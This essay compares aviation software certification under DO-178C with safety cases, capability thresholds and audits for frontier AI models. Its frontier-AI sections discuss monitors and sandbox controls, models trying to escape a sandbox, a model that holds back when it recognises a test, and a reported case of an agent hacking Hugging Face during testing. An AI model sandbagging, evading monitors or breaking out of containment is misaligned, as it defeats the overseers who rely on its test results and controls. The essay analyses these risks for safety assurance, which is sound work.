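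Human reviewers can use knowledge that the classifier lacks, but there are too few of them to check every flagged request. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, of which 10,000 are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would miss 500 harmful requests and produce about a million false alarms. At a minute each, reviewing the flagged requests would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days, and only about one flagged request in a hundred would be seriously harmful. The system would have to refuse most flagged requests at once and leave any review for later.

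The reviewers would also never see the 500 harmful requests that the classifier missed, because they see only flagged requests. The developer could give them a random sample of unflagged requests, but only about one in two million of those is harmful. A daily sample of 10,000 would include a harmful request about once every 200 days on average.

The classifier and the model may also share weaknesses, since developers often train them on similar material or build one from the other. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the classifier misses 1 in 100 harmful answers on average. If the failures were independent, 1 in 100,000 dangerous requests would produce a harmful answer that the classifier missed. But if the requests the model fails on are unusually hard, perhaps because they are in a language with little training data, the classifier might miss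 half of the harmful answers. The rate would then be 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher. A developer can check for this by testing the classifier on answers where the model actually failed, instead of on a general collection of harmful text.

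## Written safety arguments in place of a list of objectives

DO-178C lists the evidence an applicant must produce, but it rarely explains why that evidence makes the software safe. An applicant certifying ordinary software can manage without the explanation because the authorities accept the list. But nobody can write meaningful requirements for the individual weights of a neural network, and an applicant who wants to offer other evidence has to know what those requirements were for.

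### The argument behind DO-178C

NASA's Explicate '78 project tried to write down the missing reasoning. Holloway and Graydon expressed DO-178C as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Each step has a claim, the premises that support it, and a warrant, which is the reason the premises are enough. Holloway and Graydon used the standard's wording wherever they could and did not guess at reasons it left out.

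This is one branch of their argument for level D, applied to the invented airliner's go-around software. The branch applies even though that software is at level A, because each level includes the objectives of the levels below it.

| Step | In DO-178C | On the invented airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety | The program commands a go-around when it should |
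| Premise | The high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements | The limits of 200 feet, 20 metres and half a second express "do not continue near the ground when the position is in doubt" |
| Support for that premise | The high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to them | Reviewers compare the two sets, look for contradictions and follow the links |
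| Evidence | Software verification results | The records of those reviews |

The top claim also needs a second premise, that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. The two premises together show only that the program is correct, so its safety still depends on the separate assessment of the system requirements.

The weak point of the branch is the warrant in the third row. Holloway and Graydon could find no reason, in the standard or its supporting document, why showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is enough for level D, so their warrant just asserts that it is. DO-178C also doesn't define "accurate", so they had to assume that everyone involved had agreed on a definition.

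At level C, the same claim needs three more premises: that the requirements are verifiable, that they follow the team's written standards, and that the algorithms in them are accurate. An inaccurate algorithm could cause as many errors at level D. Presumably the committee thought the extra checking was not worth the effort when the worst outcome was minor, but the standard doesn't give a reason.

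Holloway and Graydon also separated the main argument, about the software itself, from a confidence argument about whether to trust the evidence. They put planning, quality assurance and control of document versions in the confidence argument. They put the low-level requirements there too, and several experts on the standard agreed. All the differences between levels A and B are also in the confidence argument.

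This arrangement gives an applicant with a neural network some flexibility. If low-level requirements exist to raise confidence that a program meets its high-level requirements, the applicant could raise that confidence with other evidence instead. But without a proper warrant, nobody knows how much confidence the low-level requirements add, so the applicant doesn't know how much the other evidence must provide.

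Researchers at the University of York and the British company QinetiQ had already tried this kind of substitution. They built arguments that a mathematical proof could be at least as convincing as the tests it replaced. The group that wrote the DO-178C supplement on formal methods considered the researchers' unpublished results.

The reconstruction also revealed that every branch of the argument ends in documents assumed to be complete, although no objective requires a team to show that its requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon suspect that assessors differ in how much proof of completeness they demand and in what they think each objective is for. This could explain why some applicants report needing much more effort than others to get approval.

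### The Overarching Properties

Holloway and Graydon thought it feasible to replace the objectives with an entirely argument-based alternative. A working group that included NASA and the FAA was already developing one, called the Overarching Properties. An applicant has to show that the system has three properties, which Luettig and colleagues set out as follows:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete when compared with the behaviour people want.
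- **Correctness:** the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** no part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has an unacceptable impact.

The applicant chooses how to argue for each property, and breaks the argument down until every remaining premise rests directly on evidence.

Paul, Prince and colleagues applied the properties to a learned system for autonomous flight that aligns an aircraft with the runway, in a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). They assess the system's safety at several levels to find failure conditions inherent to machine learning, and use arguments built from premises to identify and reduce the risks. The system is at design assurance level A, two levels above the cap in Europe and in the draft industry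 standard. The properties have no such cap, so the authority would have to decide whether the argument was good enough. The report is research and does not approve the system for use.

The invented airliner's runway finder does a similar job, and each property raises a different difficulty for it.

At an airport with two parallel runways, the network could report the centreline of the wrong one to within 10 metres and still meet its requirement. That is a failure of intent, and tests written from the requirement would not reveal it. The labelled images are also part of the definition, so if the people labelling them mark a disused runway as valid, the network will learn to treat it as valid.

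Learning assurance mostly addresses the correctness property. The "foreseeable operating conditions" in the definition of correctness resemble the operational design domain, and they leave out any condition that nobody thought of.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show. In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace code that no requirement calls for and remove it, but in a network the same weights produce both required and unrequired behaviour. If the team started with a network that someone else had trained to recognise animals and vehicles, some of that ability probably remains, and a lorry parked on the grass might shift the estimated centreline. The team can't find and delete that ability, so its argument would have to rely on something outside the network, such as a monitor that limits how far any wrong estimate can steer the aircraft.

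Luettig and colleagues tried both the properties and EASA's process on ADIMA, a prototype that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft's shared computers by the lights' electrical behaviour. Mistaking a light's colour has no safety effect, but treating some other device as a light and sending it commands could start a fire, which they class as catastrophic. A network that only sorts lights by colour would also assign a colour to a motor, so ADIMA has a second network that rejects unfamiliar readings.

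The team met key objectives of EASA's process, but many of the others didn't apply because EASA had designed them around human users. The properties helped the team find several defeaters (reasons an argument might fail) in the machine learning it had used. This experience shows that a general list can include many questions that are irrelevant to a particular system, but because it comes from one team working on its own system, it doesn't show that the properties lead to safer products.

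### What became of the properties at the FAA

In 2018 Holloway and Graydon expected the properties, if successful, to become the basis of an optional route to approval. They seem to have remained a research topic, and no FAA circular appears to have made them a standard way to comply. Daw, Beecher and colleagues tried them on an industrial case in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, while NASA, the FAA and companies were still evaluating them. The FAA's *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) then took a first step towards using them for learned systems, and the runway study followed in July 2026.

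An applicant can still propose a written safety argument, because the law has never required DO-178C. Such arguments also suit the FAA's project-by-project approach because, as Luettig and colleagues explain, they give applicants a flexible way to propose new methods. But they create more work for the authority, because an assessor can check most of DO-178C's objectives against a familiar pattern but has to think through a new argument from the beginning.

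### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Several industries and the British armed forces used safety cases long before AI developers did. Anthropic uses the UK AI Security Institute's definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The definition also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Holloway and Graydon criticise the same adjectives in a British defence standard because a safety case that lacks these qualities is still a safety case, and someone has to be able to reject it.

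In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Earlier that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues had identified three main explanations: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or it can be trusted not to try. A fourth relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people already trust. The UK AI Security Institute has helped to write outlines of the first two kinds of argument.

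**The model lacks the ability.** The developer lists the steps that such an attack would need, builds a test for each, and shows that the model fails an essential one. The argument assumes that a model that fails these tests would also fail in a real attack. This is true only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, with equally good tools and instructions. The argument also stops holding as models improve, and a new tool from someone else can undermine it even if the model stays the same.

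**Safeguards hold.** The developer accepts that the model could carry out the attack but argues that safeguards would prevent it. For example, the model might run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access and a monitor watching its actions. The evidence comes from attempts to defeat these safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Failed attempts are useful evidence that the safeguards would stop attackers of similar or lesser ability, but not more capable ones.

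**The model can be trusted.** The developer accepts that the model has the ability and opportunity to cause harm, but argues that it would not. The evidence might be the model's behaviour in tests, its training, and what researchers can learn about its internal workings. This is the least developed kind of argument. OpenAI states that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to behave as people intend) to prevent harm during the research phase.

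A developer can combine the arguments so that a mistake in one need not defeat the whole safety case. But they can also fail together, like two programs written from the same faulty specification. If a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, it looks less able than it is, makes no attempt to escape from the sandbox, and behaves well. Its undetected awareness of the test would weaken all three arguments.

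Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments, but stresses that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a full case would support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. That bound depends on how sure reviewers are of the premises. If a case needs five premises and reviewers are 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%. A false premise wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but the argument would no longer show that one was unlikely.

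### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI began using safety cases in the second half of 2026, after several incidents with its own models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

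The document has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors would detect problems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the technical measures. Developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking the run. The automated graders that score a model's work should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that earns higher scores, making that reasoning less informative for monitors.

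The review process is described by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report:

1. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
2. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
3. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.
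4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

Much of this is closer to DO-178C than to a free-form argument. For example, keeping tamper-proof records of what the models did is an objective that an auditor can check without judging any reasoning. Most of the review steps would belong in the confidence argument that Holloway and Graydon separated out. DO-178C also lets colleagues check each other's work, but the largest difference is that a public authority then approves the result. OpenAI's vetoes belong to people whose own company is waiting for the model, although auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify the case.

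The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September plan would be enough, but thought fully implementing it would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were.

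### What an agreed list provides

An agreed list of objectives makes omissions visible. If an aircraft developer skips the tests of abnormal inputs, an assessor finds an empty row in a table. If the author of a safety case never considers that a model might pass information to another model, the reviewer has no list to check against and has to think of the problem unaided.

Without a list of objectives, outsiders also can't easily compare two developers. One company's case might rest on a thousand attempts to break its sandbox and another's on fifty, yet both could conclude that the risk is acceptable. The more careful company pays for its extra work but can't show that its rival did less. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has complained of having to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories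 applied comparable standards.

In December 2026 OpenAI proposed common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. It did not specify how the standards would be enforced. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Such a body could turn arguments that several companies have found useful into shared objectives, much as the committees behind DO-178C did for aircraft software.

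### Confirmation bias

Critics of safety cases raise the more basic objection that someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known of these critics is Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the experiment on independently written programs. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Psychologists have good evidence that people in general tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers rising by two" and tested only sets that fitted it. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one. Testing 1, 2, 3, which breaks the guessed rule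 but fits the real one, would have shown them the mistake.

The best-known evidence about safety cases comes from the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the key dangers. The review also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some thirty years of flying, and that this assumption had fatally undermined the work. The people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

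One accident can't show that safety cases are worse than lists of objectives. People can also test an assumption under favourable conditions when they follow a prescribed process, as Boeing did with its unrealistic simulator tests of MCAS, which were part of an accepted certification process. A direct comparison would need similar systems assessed both ways, and no such study seems to exist for frontier models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about safety cases for these models "nascent".

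OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible precaution because it gives someone the job of finding what is wrong. It will probably work better against bad reasoning than against missing evidence. A dissenter can point out that fifty attempts to escape are too few. But if the training team never recorded how the model behaved when it believed nobody was watching, the dissenter can only ask for another experiment, and there may be no time for one if the run is due to start the next day.

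### Why frontier AI has no such list yet

Supporters of safety cases can reply that nobody knows enough to write the list of objectives. Aviation had a decade of experience with earlier versions of DO-178 before it settled on most of today's objectives. Luettig and colleagues say that regulators still lack the practical experience to establish best practices for learned components on aircraft. Frontier models are newer than those components and change faster. A list written in 2023 might have concentrated on harmful answers in conversation and barely covered agents escaping from a sandbox.

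A premature list of objectives can also give false assurance. An applicant with a simple neural network could meet the structural coverage objective and learn almost nothing from it. In a written argument, the applicant would have to explain why the coverage result supports the claim, and the weakness of that evidence would be much easier to see.

The reply is convincing about detailed objectives, but it doesn't justify leaving everything open. An authority can require every developer to answer the same questions and let each choose its own method, as the Overarching Properties do. For a frontier model, one question could be what evidence shows that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. A developer with no good answer would have to admit that in the document.

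How much developers can learn from one another also depends on what they disclose. According to 卜, OpenAI intends to publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents and to give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to its safety cases. If other developers never see those cases, each company will have to discover the same weak arguments on its own.

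## Assigning a level to a model with no fixed function

Whether a developer writes a safety argument or works through a list of objectives, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Aviation engineers decide this by grading how severe the worst failure of a stated function would be. A frontier model has no stated function, so safety engineers cannot grade its failures this way.

### Why a risk assessment needs a use

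*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains the difficulty in safety engineering terms. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Both depend on what the system is doing and for whom. A model that confuses two similar drug names does no harm when it helps with a crossword, but it could kill a patient if a pharmacy relies on it.

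Engineers normally narrow the assessment by declaring an operational design domain, but general-purpose models have none. Khlaaf argues that this has made evaluating their safety "intractable", because they have too many possible applications, each with its own risks.

Khlaaf herself compares general models with aircraft. An authority certifies a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle. She therefore thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, covering five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier may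 miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data under-represents some skin tones. She rates the severity "critical" and the frequency "probable".

Khlaaf's categories are a checklist to help an assessor think of hazards, and they don't set measurable limits as an aircraft component's operational design domain does. The runway finder's domain, for example, includes a bank angle of up to 15 degrees, and software can check in flight whether the aircraft is within that limit. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes ways to define such parameters explicitly and classifies the data a component could encounter in operation. No instrument can measure whether a conversation falls under "human health", and a conversation about cooking can turn into one about a food allergy within a sentence.

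A developer could define a general assistant's function as behaving the way the developer's published rules describe, so that any departure from the rules would be a failure. The severity of a failure would still depend on how the model is used. Ignoring an instruction to be brief and ignoring an instruction not to delete a file would both be failures under this definition, which gives no basis for ranking them.

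Khlaaf's remedy also requires someone to choose the model's use in advance, which an airline does when it builds a product but a person typing into an open chatbot does not.

The best objection is that some harms don't depend on any product. A model that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous even while it is still in the developer's laboratory. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that one of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. For such dangers, an assessor can start from a particular harm instead of a function. This makes part of the problem tractable, but only for harms that someone has thought to list.

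### One model in three jobs

Suppose the airline that flies the invented airliner uses one frontier model for three jobs. The model runs on an onboard computer, because levels A to E, strictly speaking, apply only to software carried on the aircraft. The classifications are also invented.

| Use | Worst wrong answer | Effect | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passenger information assistant:** answers questions about connections and meals | Gives a passenger the wrong gate | No safety effect | E |
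| **Maintenance advice:** tells a mechanic whether a worn part is within limits | Passes a brake that is too worn | Major: the aircraft needs more runway to stop, but its other brakes work | C |
| **Check on air traffic instructions:** compares the controller's words with the altitude a lone pilot has set | Gives no warning when the controller said 5,000 feet and the pilot set 4,000 | Hazardous: the aircraft descends towards terrain or other traffic, and only its last-resort warnings remain | B |

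The model's weights are the same in all three jobs. The levels differ because the surroundings do, and a level can change without any change to the model. If a second pilot also listens to the controller, a missed warning might be only major, and the check would need level C. If the mechanic must look up the limit in the manual before signing, bad advice might be only minor. The passenger assistant would no longer be level E if it started answering questions about when to wear a seat belt.

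The same error rate can be tolerable in one job and unacceptable in another. Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 answers. If passengers ask 5,000 questions a day, about five answers a day are wrong. For the check on instructions, suppose the pilot receives 20 instructions an hour and sets 1 in 500 wrongly, which is one mistake every 25 hours. The model would miss one such mistake about every 25,000 flight hours. The usual target for a hazardous failure condition is one in 10 million hours, so the model's error rate is 400 times too high.

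If the airline cancelled all three products and kept only the model's weights, an engineer could still measure how often the model misreads a number. But those errors would have no effect on an aircraft to classify, so the model would have no level.

### Giving every model the level of its worst use

Aviation already applies a rule like this to shared equipment. An operating system that runs programs at levels E, C and B needs at least level B, because its failure could affect all of them. The same rule would put the airline's model at level B. The passenger assistant, which would have no objectives to meet on its own, would then depend on a model that has to meet 69 objectives.

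The rule works for an aircraft computer because its designers know every program that runs on it. A frontier model has no complete list of uses, and someone could always propose connecting it to the flight controls. Every model would then need level A. No large neural network can currently meet that level, so the rule would prohibit the passenger assistant as well as the automatic pilot.

Banning dangerous uses in the terms of service doesn't justify taking them off the list, because a ban doesn't physically prevent a use the way leaving out a cable does. If a developer relied on the ban to justify a lower level, a single customer who ignored it would invalidate the assessment.

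### Assessing each application

EASA takes this approach in its proposed guidance, where it would consider a language model for a particular job but excludes general AI. Limiting the job can make the assessment much easier. The airline could have ordinary software look up the gate in the airport's database and insert it into the reply, so that the model only writes the sentence around it.

The model still brings its other abilities into the product. A passenger with chest pain might ask the assistant whether to wait until landing to tell anyone. If the model recommends rest and a glass of water, the passenger could die, even though the airline never offered medical help. The assessor has to consider what people will ask as well as what the airline intended. The airline could add a fixed reply that calls the cabin crew, but the system would then have to recognise medical questions reliably.

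Each airline would also have to gather evidence about a model it did not train, often repeating other customers' tests. Separate assessments can miss shared failures. Suppose 200 airlines use the same model for maintenance advice, and each correctly classifies the effect of a wrong answer on one aircraft as major. An update then makes the model misread one table of brake limits. Mechanics at all 200 airlines could approve worn brakes on the same morning, which no airline's assessment would have covered.

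Despite these problems, assessing the application is the only way to assign a level in aviation's sense, because it identifies an effect that engineers can classify. The model's developer could reduce the repetition by supplying evidence once for many customers.

### The model as a reusable component

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), also known as AC 20-148, introduced a procedure for transferring accepted software evidence between companies. An FAA engineer called it "a first in avionics", according to Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005). Before the circular, a company that wanted to sell the same program for many aircraft, as makers of operating systems commonly did, had to submit its evidence again for each system or trace it back to an earlier approval. The FAA still lists the circular as active, although it refers to DO-178B, the previous edition of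 the standard.

The procedure works like this:

1. The component's developer specifies its intended use, software level, interfaces and limitations. The developer also analyses any behaviour that could cause trouble for users, such as delays in passing on data.
2. For every DO-178B objective at that level, the developer claims full, partial or no credit and lists the assumptions behind the claim. Full credit means that the company installing the component has no work left to do on that objective.
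3. An applicant uses the component in a real project. The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved that product.
4. A later applicant can reuse the evidence without another FAA review if the component is unchanged, is within its stated limits and raises no new concerns. The applicant must still confirm the assumptions and complete the remaining objectives.
5. If anyone changes the component, the letter doesn't apply to the new version.

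The letter also states that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project". The FAA warns that a component is unlikely to satisfy every objective. The component's developer usually can't trace requirements to an aircraft system that someone else will design, or show that the component's design decisions are safe in that system.

An operating system can still have a level before anyone chooses an aircraft, because it has a function of its own. It runs each program for its allotted time and keeps programs out of one another's memory. Its maker might guarantee that a program allotted 5 milliseconds in every 50 will receive them if the processor is a particular type and all the programs together are allotted no more than 45 of the 50. The team building the go-around software can check both conditions and then rely on the guarantee, without the maker needing to know what that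 software does.

For a component with no fixed function, the level describes how rigorously the maker developed it, and so how critical a function it can support. The maker can choose level A in advance, hoping to sell to more customers.

Precise guarantees take work even for operating systems. In *Consider FAA AC 20-148*, a discussion among developers of the RTEMS operating system, Huber quotes a typical requirement that an operation "shall complete within X time units". Such limits are difficult to state for RTEMS because it runs on many different systems. The maker can solve this by giving a limit for each processor or by telling customers how to measure the time.

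A frontier model's developer would struggle to write a comparable specification:

| Entry | Operating system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Run each program for its allotted time | Respond usefully to a request |
| Inputs | A fixed set of commands with permitted values | Any text up to a maximum length |
| Performance | 5 milliseconds in every 50, under stated conditions | 97% correct on a particular set of questions |
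| Functions the customer doesn't need | Deactivated, with evidence that they can't run by accident | Stored in the same weights as the functions the customer does need |
| Effect of a change | Engineers trace it to the affected requirements, code and tests | New weights may change any answer |

The airline can't use the 97% to calculate how often the model will mishear an altitude over a noisy radio. Even if the developer added an assumption that customers will use the model only for questions like those in the test, the airline couldn't show that the assumption held, because it couldn't check whether a controller's next instruction was like the test questions.

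Parts of the procedure would still be useful. A developer could supply a fixed version of the model, its memory needs and response times, the origin of its training data, and a list of known problems. The FAA also requires a component's developer to keep a list of its users and share reports of problems in service, which would help the 200 airlines with the misread brake table. This evidence could earn partial credit for many applications, but it would not give the model a level. A provider that replaced the model without notice every few months would have to start again each time.

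### Grading a model by its dangerous abilities

AI developers already grade models without choosing an application. They look for abilities that could contribute to severe harm and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and, for a public release, protection against misuse, while High capability in self-improvement triggers only the security controls. The same analysis found that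 OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model, Astra. By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find new weaknesses in many strongly defended computer systems and work out how to attack them. It needs suitable tools and access, but no human has to direct it at every stage.

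By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished version of the framework. It later proposed thresholds shared across the industry and suggested measuring models partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would emphasize whether people can still monitor the model, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity is convenient because it applies to any language model, but it is even less directly related to a particular harm than the 2025 categories are.

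Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. Its first policy paired levels of capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses AI Safety Levels only for existing safeguards. For future models, Anthropic found a list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must argue. The policy has four thresholds:

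- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy that the model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating the work of large research teams, or dramatically accelerating it

Anthropic revised the wording of these thresholds in April, May and July 2026, while aviation's five levels have had the same basis since 1992. Anthropic acknowledges that the research threshold has been hard to define precisely, and says it can't commit by itself to its recommendations for the industry.

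These capability thresholds resemble levels A to E in that greater danger leads to stricter requirements, but they depend on what a model can do when it works, whereas assurance levels depend on what happens when an item fails. Aircraft engineers know a program's level before they write it and use that level to decide how carefully to build the program. AI developers can estimate a model's abilities in advance but have to test the model to find out what it can do, and the result mainly determines how well they must guard it.

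An authority would need to assign both a capability grade and an assurance level, because neither can replace the other. If the airline's model had Critical cyber capability, it would have the same grade whether it was recommending meals or checking altitudes, and the grade would not show how often it misheard "five thousand". A much weaker model might stay below every capability threshold and still approve worn brakes. But an aviation-style assessment of the passenger assistant could easily overlook its ability to attack computers.

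### The EU AI Act's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act combines them to some extent. Many duties for AI systems depend on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An airline's system for answering questions about flight connections is not normally high-risk, but a system that used the same model to rank applicants for cabin-crew jobs normally would be, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* proposes using operational design domains to help show that a high-risk system meets the Act's seven requirements, which is possible because such a system has a defined purpose.

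The Act also places duties on the developer of a general-purpose model, however customers use it. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training material, follow a copyright policy, and give customers the information they need to understand what the model can and can't do. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest the presumption.

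This division is sensible because the developer knows how it trained the model and the airline knows how people will use it. The link between them is weaker than in the FAA's procedure for reusable components, because the airline receives information about the model but no list of which objectives the developer has met and which remain.

The two sets of duties also leave a gap. A business that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system takes on the duties of that system's provider. But a private person who asks the chatbot whether to see a doctor about a lump is not a provider, and the chatbot's developer may never have offered it for diagnosis. The duties on the model still apply, but nobody has to assess that use.

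### Assurance levels for audits

"Assurance level" has another meaning in proposals for auditing AI companies. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, outside auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they audit continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

These levels describe how much confidence people can have in the auditors' conclusions, not how severe a failure would be or how carefully the developer built the model. An AAL-4 audit could conclude, with great confidence, that a model is dangerous. The closest counterparts in aviation are the independence of the people who check the work and the authority's access to the evidence.

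An audit also needs a claim to check. Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, told the US government that without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, accountability practices can have an effect only by assessing claims already specified. If a developer claims only to have tested a model for cyberattacks, even a thorough audit may show little more than that the tests took place. Someone still has to decide which claims must hold for a model used for air traffic instructions.

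### Harm without a failure

An aviation hazard assessment covers what happens if a function stops or works incorrectly. This is usually enough because the function itself is useful and fairly harmless. For example, displaying the correct altitude does not need a severity class.

A frontier model can cause harm while doing what the user asked. Suppose an airline asks for the cheapest crew roster that the regulations allow. The model complies, but its roster puts the most tiring flights one after another, and pilots start to make mistakes. A list of failures would not include this outcome, because the arithmetic was right and the model followed its instructions. A model that helps a user cause harm on purpose is also doing what it was asked.

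Khlaaf argues that AI developers obscure this problem when they treat alignment with human values as if it were safety. In her view, alignment is a requirement, like any other statement of what people want from a system. Safety engineers must also ask what harm could follow even if the system met that requirement perfectly.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm as separate values. It also lists harmful instructions from users or developers separately from failures that originate with the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi notes that the Spec's values often conflict.

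Engineers could extend the hazard assessment by asking who might be hurt if each function works as intended. For example, a pilot may come to rely on the check on air traffic instructions and listen less carefully. The airline could then train pilots to prevent this, or test their attention in a simulator. The question is useful for a defined product, but nobody could list every function of an open chatbot that might cause harm by working as intended.

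### Harm beyond the loss of an aircraft

The aviation scale also leaves out some kinds of harm. If the passenger assistant consistently gave worse help to disabled passengers, the failure would not affect flight safety, so the assistant would remain at level E with no objectives to meet. Khlaaf's scale would put discrimination that may lead to physical or mental harm in the second-highest of its four classes.

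Aviation's worst class covers the loss of an aircraft, which might kill a few hundred people. Anthropic's policy covers harms as severe as threats to human existence. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which has caused about 7 million reported deaths, as many as the loss of more than 23,000 airliners with 300 people on each. Khlaaf's scale doesn't distinguish a plane crash from a pandemic either, because its highest class starts at a single death.

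An authority could try to extend aviation's principle that worse failures must be less likely. If the permitted probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, one catastrophe in a billion hours would become one in about 23 trillion. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 70 trillion hours of operation without a failure to support that figure. Even this may be too lenient, because investigators can learn from a crash and make other airliners safer, but nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

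Adding a level above A would therefore be easy in theory, but someone would have to decide what evidence it required. For a large neural network, developers can't yet produce even the evidence that level A requires. For the worst harms, the only safe decision may be not to build or release the model, and no DO-178C level represents that decision.

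## Accidental faults and deliberate attackers

Aviation's design assurance levels and failure probabilities describe accidental failures, such as those caused by a broken wire, a programming mistake or a bird strike. Unlike these causes, an attacker looks for the weakest part of the aircraft and can keep trying until something fails.

Aviation therefore has a separate process for deliberate interference. According to RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (DO-356A/ED-203A, 2018), existing safety processes had not had to consider intentional disruption. Torens notes in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards* that DO-178C contains no cybersecurity guidance. A companion standard, DO-326A/ED-202A, sets out the security process, and DO-356A supplies the methods.

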